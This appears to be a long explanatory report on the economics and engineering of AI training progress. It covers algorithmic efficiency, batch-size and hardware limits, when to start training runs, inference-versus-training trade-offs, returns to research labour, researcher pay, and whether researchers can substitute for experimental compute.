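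1. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. Dividing by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a gain of about 3.
3. To remove the effect of the extra compute, it trains another model with the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ FLOP.
4. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

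The first calculation, which uses invented numbers, overstates the gain only modestly because compute tripled between the two models. If the new methods' gain grew as quickly with compute as the Transformer's measured gain over the LSTM, tripling compute would multiply it by about 1.5. The gain of 3.3 in the first calculation would then be 2.2 at fixed compute. Most innovations in the ablations barely changed the scaling slope, so the typical overstatement should be smaller. A study that kept an LSTM as its baseline while compute grew a thousandfold would overstate the gain by a factor of about 15.

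Davidson's correction covers only methods that a company has already found. With fixed compute, the company might find fewer new ones, because a method that helps only in large runs can look useless in small tests. Josephson's article for Epoch AI includes Davidson's reply that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outside researchers have.

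Companies could settle much of this by publishing both of Davidson's calculations for successive generations of models. They would have to train models with each year's methods at the previous year's scale and report the scaling curves, including the compute used for teacher models and generated data. Repeating Patel and Han's experiment at a larger scale would help separate the effects of data from those of algorithms.

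OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of the company's base models (the models before post-training) on text they had not seen, starting with GPT-3.5. Loss alone does not show how much of an improvement came from compute, data or methods, and these figures leave out the effects of post-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable.

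Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, extensive access for a 2026 study of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, Anthropic then removed much of the data from the public report.

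## How much time can be saved by buying more chips?

A developer that has settled on a model and a training method can finish sooner by using more chips. If the work divides perfectly, twice as many chips halve the time at no extra cost, because each chip runs for half as long. But training proceeds in steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, which limits how much time extra chips can save.

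### Batch size and the critical batch size

In each step, the model processes a set of training examples called a *batch*. The training software calculates the *gradient*, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on those examples. It then adjusts all the parameters to reduce the loss and moves on to the next batch. The *batch size* is the number of examples in a batch or, for language models, usually the number of tokens. Chips can split a batch between them, so a larger batch lets more chips work at once.

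The gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient for all the data. A larger batch averages out some of the noise, so each step makes more progress and training needs fewer of them. Once the estimate is accurate, more examples add almost nothing. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the resulting trade-off:

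(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples processed along the way. S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of each. The *critical batch size* is E_min / S_min. Since the batch size is E / S, the formula gives both quantities for any batch size:

| Batch size, as a multiple of the critical size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
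|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Suppose the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so that every step takes equally long. Going from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size takes ten times as many chips and makes the run 5.5 times faster, for 1.8 times the computation. The next tenfold increase in chips cuts the steps from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, which makes the run only 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times the computation. Adding more chips beyond the critical size can at most halve the run time at that size.

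McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory on eight tasks. The largest useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of images in image recognition to millions of moments of play for a system that learned the video game Dota 2. The *gradient noise scale*, which compares how much the gradient varies between examples with the size of the gradient itself, predicted these batch sizes to within about a factor of ten. McCandlish and colleagues call several of the assumptions in their derivation unfounded, and their experiments did not include today's large language models.

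### How the critical batch size grows

If the critical batch size grew as fast as the training data, developers could train ever larger models in the same number of steps by adding chips. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Cerebras measured how fast it grows for language models. They trained models with different batch sizes and amounts of text, and calculated how much text the models needed at each batch size to reach the same loss. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text and did not depend on model size. Zhang and others had found almost the same growth rate in 2024 with a different training setup.

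With ten times as much text, a developer can use batches about three times as large but also needs about three times as many steps, so extra chips make up for only part of the growth in training data.

A developer who wants to finish training sooner may do better to train a smaller model on more text, because the extra text raises the critical batch size and the smaller model needs less computation per step. When Bergsma and colleagues used large batches, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter beat models with 610 million parameters and the usual 20 tokens per parameter on both time and computation. The speed advantage depends on how the chips share the work. If they could process a large model as quickly as a small one, large models trained on less text would be faster, though they would still take more computation.

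The formula from 2018 also has a known fault. It implies that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data, whereas in practice very small batches do worse. One of the models that Bergsma and colleagues trained had its lowest loss, 2.563, with 252 text sequences per batch. The loss was 2.579 with 63 sequences and 2.891 with 8,064. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a formula without this fault, which gives batch size and steps separate terms:

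L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / B^β + c / S^γ

N is again the number of parameters, B is the batch size in tokens and S is the number of steps. The other letters are constants. The third term is large when the batch is too small, and the last term is large when there are too few steps, so any given amount of text has a best batch size between these extremes. Fitted to 246 results from earlier training runs, the formula implies that the best batch size grows as the amount of text to the power 0.57. The fitted L₀ is close to zero, which is a weakness because text is never fully predictable.

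Other fits that Schaipp lists have exponents from 0.38 to 0.69, so if a developer uses 100 times as much text, the best batch becomes between 6 and 24 times as large. Small experiments therefore leave a lot of doubt about how many chips a very large run could use well.

The critical batch size also changes during a training run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured it at different points in the training of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained saved copies from each point on another 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest one that did not noticeably raise the loss. For both models, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale gave values several orders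 of magnitude too low, so developers who relied on it might use far fewer chips than they could.

Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch size that doubled twice during training. It needed 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss. If each step took the same time, the run would be about 1.75 times faster without using more text. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) also found that batches could be made larger with little effect on loss. With 10.4 billion tokens of text and a different optimiser, raising the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the loss by no more than 0.004 and cut the number of steps to an eighth.

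### Moving data between chips

Even with a large enough batch, chips spend time exchanging results. Developers can divide the work by giving each chip part of the batch, part of the calculation within a layer of the network, a different group of layers, or different experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Each method needs its own kind of communication, and chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for data as the same work is divided more finely.

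In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) simulated how large a three-month run could get before this waiting became a serious problem. With Nvidia's H100 chips, utilisation starts to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 200 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs have probably passed. At the 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar used in earlier examples, such a run would cost about $44 billion.

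Above that size, extra chips still speed up training but at a falling rate, until *latency* stops them from helping at all. Latency is the minimum delay in an operation, however little data it involves. The calculation goes as follows:

1. One matrix multiplication, together with the communication it needs, takes at least 9 microseconds.
2. A model with 100 layers needs 400 of these one after another in each training step, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
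3. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can read about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model with about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

No number of chips could complete a larger run in three months under these assumptions. At current prices, cost would limit runs to far smaller sizes, since even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars.

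The limits are tighter for a developer that wants to finish sooner. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, the largest possible run grows with the square of the time available, so each limit is a ninth as large for a one-month run as for a three-month run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 200 times smaller than the three-month limit, so a developer with 14 times as many chips could shorten it from three months to about a week, which is the shortest efficient time. The size limits could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, so the true minimum could be anywhere from less than a day to a couple of months.

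Better hardware would push back the point at which utilisation falls, but mainly if several parts improved together:

| Hardware for a three-month run | Size at which utilisation falls (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 chips with 2024 networks | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all the chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

Larger batches could help even more, because the size limits grow with the square of the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get a limit of about 3 × 10³³ FLOP if batches can grow as fast as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has estimated. They consider this rather optimistic. If very large models can use batches of 17 million tokens, the size Merrill and colleagues measured, instead of 4 million, the latency limit alone would rise about 18-fold.

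The simulation leaves out chip failures, which become more common as clusters grow. When Meta trained the language model OPT on a cluster of 128 machines, failures kept the training from running for more than a day or two at a time.

### Chips that arrive later

A developer can't use new chips until the chips have been delivered, a data centre has been built and there is enough power to run them. Paying more to speed up one of these may save no time if another will take longer.

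Suppose a run would take three months on the chips a developer already has. Doubling the number of chips would cut that to six weeks. A developer that had to wait for the new chips before starting would save time only if they were ready within six weeks. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips in the middle of a run, with some engineering effort. If the new chips joined after one month, the remaining two months of work would take one month, and the run would finish a month early.

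If new chips took a year or two to arrive, they would come too late to speed up a run of this length. They would still help with later models if the developer ordered them early enough. In the short term, the developer can only rent chips or move them from other work, such as experiments or serving customers.

### When it pays to wait

Sometimes a developer should leave its chips idle or use them for something else, and start training later with better technology. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when. Suppose that a model has to be finished by time T, that training starts at time s, and that the run keeps the chips and methods it started with. The effective compute that a fixed budget can deliver each year grows at a continuous rate g. (This g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor used in earlier formulas.) By the deadline,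 the run has accumulated

F = F₀ × e^(gs) × (T − s)

where F₀ is the effective compute a year that the budget could deliver at time 0. A later start raises the middle term and shortens the time left. F is largest where its derivative with respect to s is zero:

g × (T − s) − 1 = 0

so the best length for the run is T − s = 1/g.

If algorithms improve threefold a year and computation per dollar 1.35-fold, then g = ln(3) + ln(1.35) = 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The limit of about nine months that training runs may reach around 2027 comes from this calculation. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead, the best length would be 4.6 months. The size of the budget doesn't affect the best length, because more chips raise F by the same proportion whenever the run starts.

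Missing the best length by a moderate amount costs little:

| Length of run (months) | Effective compute by the deadline |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 53% |
| 4.3 | 82% |
| 8.6 | 100% |
| 12.9 | 91% |
| 17.2 | 74% |

A developer that starts only 4.3 months before its deadline loses 18% of the possible effective compute, but it can use its chips for other work until it starts.

The same rule applies to a developer that wants to reach a fixed capability as early as possible. If the run would take less than 1/g with today's technology, the developer should start now. If it would take longer, the developer should wait until it would take 1/g. A run that would take 24 months today should start after 8.8 months, when better chips and methods have cut it to 1/g, or 8.6 months. It then finishes 17.4 months from now, 6.6 months earlier than if it started today. With twice as many chips, the wait would be 2.9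 months and the model would be ready after 11.5 months. Doubling the chips therefore saves about six months, the time it takes effective compute per dollar to double.

The best length for a run changes if developers can upgrade during it. Sevilla and colleagues originally assumed slower algorithmic progress, based on image recognition. They found a best length of 6.5 months when budgets, chips and algorithms all improve over time but the run keeps the ones it started with. In a case added in May 2026, the developer spends new money on new chips during the run but cannot change its algorithms. The best length rises to 10.2 months, because the developer no longer has to delay the start to benefit from a larger budget.

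One objection is that developers seldom work towards a fixed date. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, so the largest new model in any quarter will tend to come from the company whose run is closest to the best length. Uncertainty about future progress favours shorter runs, since a long run ties up money the developer might later want to spend elsewhere. Companies that rent chips have a reason to wait even longer and then train briefly on very many chips, but this works only if the run needs a small fraction of the chips available for rent.

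### Using inference compute instead of training compute

A developer can also shorten training by accepting a weaker model and letting it use more compute on each answer. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and searching a larger tree takes more inference compute.

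Jones saved copies of the networks at different stages of training and had them play using search trees of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9 × 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the inference compute. Further training could no longer reduce inference compute this way once the tree had shrunk to a single position, because there was no search left to remove. Larger trees could not make up for less training indefinitely either, because each network's gains from them eventually levelled off.

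This exchange rate surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play would take much less compute at inference than in training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Whether the exchange saves compute overall depends on how much the developer will use the model. Suppose training takes 100 units of compute and the developer cuts it to 10. By Jones's rate, each answer then needs 15 times as much inference compute:

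| Inference planned with the fully trained model | Total with full training | Total with a tenth of the training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 101 | 25 |
| 6.4 units | 106 | 106 |
| 100 units | 200 | 1,510 |

This could save both time and compute for a company that wants answers to a few hard research questions, but a company with millions of customers would get its model sooner and pay far more to run it.

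The figure of 15 may not hold for language models. Search is reliable in Hex because the program can use the rules to determine exactly which moves are legal and who has won, but a language model often has no sure way to check its answer. A language model also generates its reasoning one token at a time, so longer reasoning makes the user wait longer, and more chips can only partly offset the delay.

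Reasoning models show that developers now rely on using more compute for inference to save compute in training. GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 despite a probably smaller training run, but OpenAI also trained the two models differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much training compute extra inference compute can replace. The tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models also combines the effects of extra training in reasoning and longer answers. Long answers can also use enough compute to cancel the saving in training.

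## How much speed can money buy by hiring researchers?

Hiring more researchers may help a developer find a better method sooner, whereas buying more chips lets it finish a known training run sooner. The gain from hiring depends on how much the new researchers' work overlaps with their colleagues' work, and on whether good ideas are getting harder to find. The economist Charles Jones included both effects in a model of productivity in 1995, and other researchers have since applied the model to chips, farming, medicine and software.

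### From research effort to better algorithms

For AI, the model is

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × L^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) captures the loss from working in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

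Suppose 100 researchers need 12 months to triple A. The table shows how long larger teams would need.

| Researchers | Months if λ = 1 | Months if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12 |
| 200 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 400 | 3 | 6 |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | 3 |

With λ at 0.5, a team of 400 halves the time but uses twice as much labour, 2,400 researcher-months instead of 1,200.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a team of constant size improves A by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, each further tripling of A takes that team longer, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. If the first tripling took 12 months, the same 100 researchers would need 3^(1−φ) times as long for the second, which is about 21 months if φ is 0.5 and 36 months if φ is 0.

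A company can keep up the pace by hiring. Dividing both sides of the formula by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

g_A = θ × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

This rate stays constant if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If L grows at a rate g_L, the top grows at λ × g_L and the bottom at (1 − φ) × g_A. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

r = g_A / g_L = λ / (1 − φ)

The ratio r is the *returns to software research*, the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Algorithms improve faster than research effort grows if r is above 1, and more slowly if it is below 1. To keep A rising threefold a year, research effort has to grow 1.7-fold a year at r = 2, threefold at r = 1 and ninefold at r = 0.5. As long as φ is below 1, progress slows when hiring stops, even if r is well above 1. That could change if AI systems did the research, because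 better algorithms would then add to research effort.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort had risen substantially across a range of industries, products and firms, while research productivity, the growth each researcher produces, had fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

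Research productivity can fall like this even when r is well above 1. As ideas became harder to find, the chip industry kept up the pace by hiring more researchers. If chip density doubled every two years for 40 years, it doubled 20 times. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, so r was nearly 5.

The value of r is much lower for the US economy as a whole. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 0.27. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's model to the same data in *Estimating Idea Production* and got 0.25, which means research effort would have to double four times for productivity to double once.

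Erdil and colleagues also found that the data give surprisingly little support to the model. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 66 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three would for estimating λ and φ separately. They could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean the number of researchers had no effect. The measure of research effort may be the problem. Bloom and colleagues dropped several cases because they could not work out which research to count. The price of light, for instance, fell because of work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

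For software, the estimates of r are higher:

| Field | Measure of research effort | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Research spending divided by pay | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Stockfish chess program, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
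| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Each of these estimates uses a single average rate of improvement for the whole period, so the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The SAT estimate is especially weak because Erdil and colleagues inferred a doubling of efficiency every two years from Moore's law and Fichte's comparison of algorithms with hardware, which measured the share of problems solved rather than speed.

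Counting authors also leaves out the compute they use for experiments. Erdil and colleagues warn that growth in this compute may explain part of the progress in software, in which case the researchers contributed less than these values of r suggest.

Stockfish has much better data, with 255 measurements of its efficiency. Research effort here is the number of tests that contributors ran each day, which is closer to experimental compute than to staff. The fitted λ is 0.39, so progress was about 31% faster when the number of daily tests doubled. But contributors may have run more tests when the program looked promising, so the tests may not have caused all of the extra progress.

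The chess program also shows that dividing one growth rate by another can give a misleading r. Its efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares growth rates in a similar way and concludes that AI software probably improves faster than research effort grows. It assumes that efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between the eight-month estimate for training and an estimate of about four months for running models, which also counts gains from cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

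To predict how much hiring would speed up its progress, a developer needs to know λ more than r, but λ is harder to measure. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, only the ratio between their growth rates can be estimated from the data. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02. Doubling the number of researchers could therefore make progress anywhere from 1.2 to 65 times as fast, a range too wide to be of much use to a developer. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, so a value below 1 seems much more likely than one above 1.

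### What developers spend on people and on chips

AI companies spend far more on compute than on staff. Wallstreetcn's *Is the Core of AI Competition Shifting* (2026), which reports a breakdown by Epoch AI, puts compute at 57% to 70% of total costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic was projected to spend $9.7 billion in 2025, with $6.8 billion going to compute and $2.9 billion to everything else, including staff. Epoch AI counted pay in shares as well as cash, but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

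OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. For 2024, news reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to an analysis of its IPO prospectus in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. In the third quarter alone, the total bill was nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

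None of these figures shows how much a company spends on researchers for each dollar it spends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research budgets between people, data, experiments and AI assistance among the biggest unknowns in the field.

With compute budgets this large, moving a small part of the money to staff could pay for many more people. A tenth of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 would have been $680 million, or 23% of its other spending. But Erdil and colleagues point out that where spending is already high, doubling it may not double research effort, because prices rise and later hires may be less productive. If a company doubles its staff budget and pay rises by half, it gets only a third more researchers. With λ at 0.5, the extra researchers would speed up progress by about 15%.

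### What a pay package reveals

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. His figure needs some caution because he was describing a competitor's offers, but a bid of that size can make commercial sense. If a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, a method that makes all of it 1% more efficient saves about $100 million a year. A 1% improvement is small, since algorithms that improve threefold a year gain that much roughly every three days.

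How much a 1% gain is worth depends on how much of the company's compute it affects:

| Compute that becomes 1% more efficient | Cost per year | Value of the gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | $0.5 billion | $5 million |
| All of OpenAI's research and development compute, 2024 | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use, at the rate of early 2026 | $12 billion | $120 million |
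| All of Anthropic's compute, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | $400 million |

A training method that helped only in final runs would have been worth $5 million to OpenAI in 2024. A method that also made OpenAI's experiments cheaper could have been worth ten times as much.

Larger gains can justify very high pay. Amodei says companies regularly find 1.2-fold gains. A gain of that size cuts the compute needed for the same result by a sixth, which saves about $1.7 billion a year on a $10 billion budget. A researcher who helped a company with that budget find such a method three weeks earlier would have saved it almost $100 million.

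Saved compute can also be worth more than it cost. According to Anthropic's prospectus, customers want more computing than the company can supply, and Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. The company has to buy capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a more efficient method may be the only way to serve more customers this year.

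These sums show what an improvement is worth to a company, not what one researcher is worth. Many people usually contribute to an improvement, and their contributions can overlap. For example, the four Transformer changes that the MIT team reversed at once gave a much smaller gain together than their separate effects implied. If a company had paid four researchers, one for each change, according to those separate effects, it would have paid for far more progress than it got.

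The company also has to compare the hire with the next-best candidate. If someone else would have found the 1% gain three months later, hiring the star adds three months of savings, or $25 million on a $10 billion annual budget.

A good idea may not stay private for long either. Denain and Wu note that competitors can pick it up from publications and rumours, or by studying how the finished model behaves. After a method leaks, its inventor still saves compute but loses the lead. If followers learn a lot this way, they should need fewer experiments and spend more of their research budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, since its share for final runs was more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, so the evidence from these companies is weak.

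Companies also bid against each other, which can push pay well above the value of the work. A company may want to keep a researcher away from a competitor, find out how the competitor trains its models, or attract other people who want to work with the new hire. And if several companies are guessing how good a researcher is, the one that overestimates the most is likely to make the highest offer.

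Hiring from a competitor does not increase the total amount of research labour. If a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, Meta may reach its next model sooner, but OpenAI may reach its own later. The field speeds up only if the researcher is more productive in the new job, perhaps because Meta provides more compute for experiments.

High pay can also distort estimates of r. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in the US economy by dividing spending by an average wage. If the average wage is $500,000, one person paid $25 million a year counts as 50 researchers. That is correct only if the person does the work of 50, which a study of exceptional researchers would need to test.

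### Exceptional researchers and research taste

People who believe that a few researchers matter more than headcount often point to *research taste*, the ability to judge which ideas deserve an experiment and which results from small models will hold up in large ones. Taste would be valuable to companies that spend most of their research compute on something other than final training runs. If each experiment costs $1 million and one idea in 20 works, a success costs $20 million on average. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten halves the average to $10 million.

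The saving depends on how many experiments the researcher directs. With 20 experiments a year, this researcher finds two methods that work instead of one, and with 2,000, finds 200 instead of 100. The same judgement is worth 100 times as much to a company that runs 2,000 experiments as to one that runs 20. Very high pay can make sense at the largest companies without an equally large difference in ability, because choosing experiments even slightly better can save them a great deal of compute.

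The best evidence for the value of exceptional researchers is indirect. In some fields, a few ideas account for much of the progress. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. In language models, two changes account for most of the gain in the MIT reconstruction. If only a few people can find such ideas, a company should pay almost anything to hire them.

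But the same pattern could arise if every researcher were equally good and large discoveries were mostly luck. If each of 1,000 equally able researchers has a 5% chance of a major discovery in any year, about 14 of them will have made two or more after four years. Those 14 would have outstanding records and could expect very large offers, but they would be no more likely than anyone else to make the next discovery.

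Successful researchers can also get more chips and stronger teams, which make further success more likely. A fair comparison would have to account for the compute each person had. Successful small teams, such as DeepSeek's, don't settle the question, because they can also build on methods that larger companies found first.

Cunningham and colleagues give a "lack of taste" as one reason why AI agents might help with only some parts of research and leave people as the bottleneck. They mention it as an example and don't measure it.

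Other evidence suggests that ordinary effort matters more than exceptional judgement. Better data contributed more than better models in Patel and Han's experiment, and companies can buy some of that data. Someone still has to decide which data to buy and how to filter it, so exceptional judgement may matter there too. The chess data shows that running more tests helped, with diminishing returns, but it doesn't show whether a few contributors supplied most of the good ideas.

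AI companies could test researchers' taste by asking them to predict which ideas will work before running a set of experiments, then comparing the predictions with the results. If the same people predicted better than their colleagues year after year, on ideas that were not their own, luck or larger compute budgets would be unlikely to explain it. Companies could then put those people in charge of choosing experiments, where their judgement would save the most compute.

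## Can researchers stand in for compute, or does research need both?

A company with few chips can keep up by hiring if researchers can replace most of the compute that experiments use. Otherwise, extra researchers will soon be waiting for chips.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. A company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will then increase its compute per researcher by σ percent. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and the company spends a larger share of its budget on compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and compute's share falls. At σ = 0, the company needs them in a fixed ratio, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame.

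The constant-elasticity production function uses σ to combine experimental compute, E, and research labour, L, into a single research input, R:

R = [s × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here s is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = E^s × L^(1−s).

With equal weights and E and L both starting at 1, raising labour 1,000-fold without adding compute increases research input only 4.9-fold if σ is 0.71. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −0.4, so the labour term falls from 1 to 1,000^−0.4, or 0.063. The compute term stays at 1, so the average of the two is 0.53, and 0.53^−2.5 is 4.9. Even unlimited labour would only reduce the labour term to zero, which limits the increase to 0.5^−2.5, or 5.7-fold. The table shows the rise in research input for other cases.

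| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 4.9 | 32 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | No limit | No limit |

Doubling a company's staff yields a gain of between 33% and 47% in every column, so σ matters little to that decision, but it matters a great deal for a 1,000-fold increase.

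The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At σ = 0.71, it falls from 5.7 to 2.4 if the weight is 0.7 and rises to 20 if the weight is 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, the effect of a 1% increase in an input equals that input's share of spending. The weight on compute at the starting point is therefore compute's share of the research budget, which no leading company has published.

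Progress may also speed up by less than research input rises. If researchers duplicate one another's work enough that λ in the law of idea production is 0.5, a 4.9-fold rise in research input makes progress only 2.2 times as fast.

### An estimate from four developers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI developers. They reasoned that a company minimising its costs will keep buying compute and hiring until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. With the constant-elasticity function, that condition becomes

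ln(E / L) = constant + σ × ln(w / p)

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of a line through the data is then an estimate of σ. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a σ of 0.71 means that compute per employee rises about 5-fold, and a σ of 2.58 means that it rises 380-fold.

They collected 27 firm-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and gave each company its own constant. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a data company that does not separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rate per FLOP of the chips each company probably used each year.

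The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. By this estimate, researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of what researchers need. As the largest training runs grow, a test that uses, say, 1% as much compute as such a run grows with them. If researchers learn mainly from tests of this kind, the input that matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to E / C, where C is training compute. The equation becomes

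ln(E / L) = constant + σ × ln(w / p) + (1 − σ) × ln(C)

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and near-frontier experiments can't replace each other at all.

An invented example shows how one history can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company expands both its largest training run and its research compute 1,000-fold and its staff tenfold. Compute per employee has risen 100-fold after a tenfold fall in its price relative to wages, which gives a σ of 2. But an experiment that uses 1% of the compute of the largest run now costs 100 times as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments as before, so the number per employee has fallen only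 tenfold after a 100-fold rise in their price, which gives a σ of 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both the raw-compute and near-frontier versions. The data for raw compute are better. But adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. In an online discussion, they said they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to, but without much confidence.

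They also repeated both regressions with other samples and methods:

| Data or method | Firm-years | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
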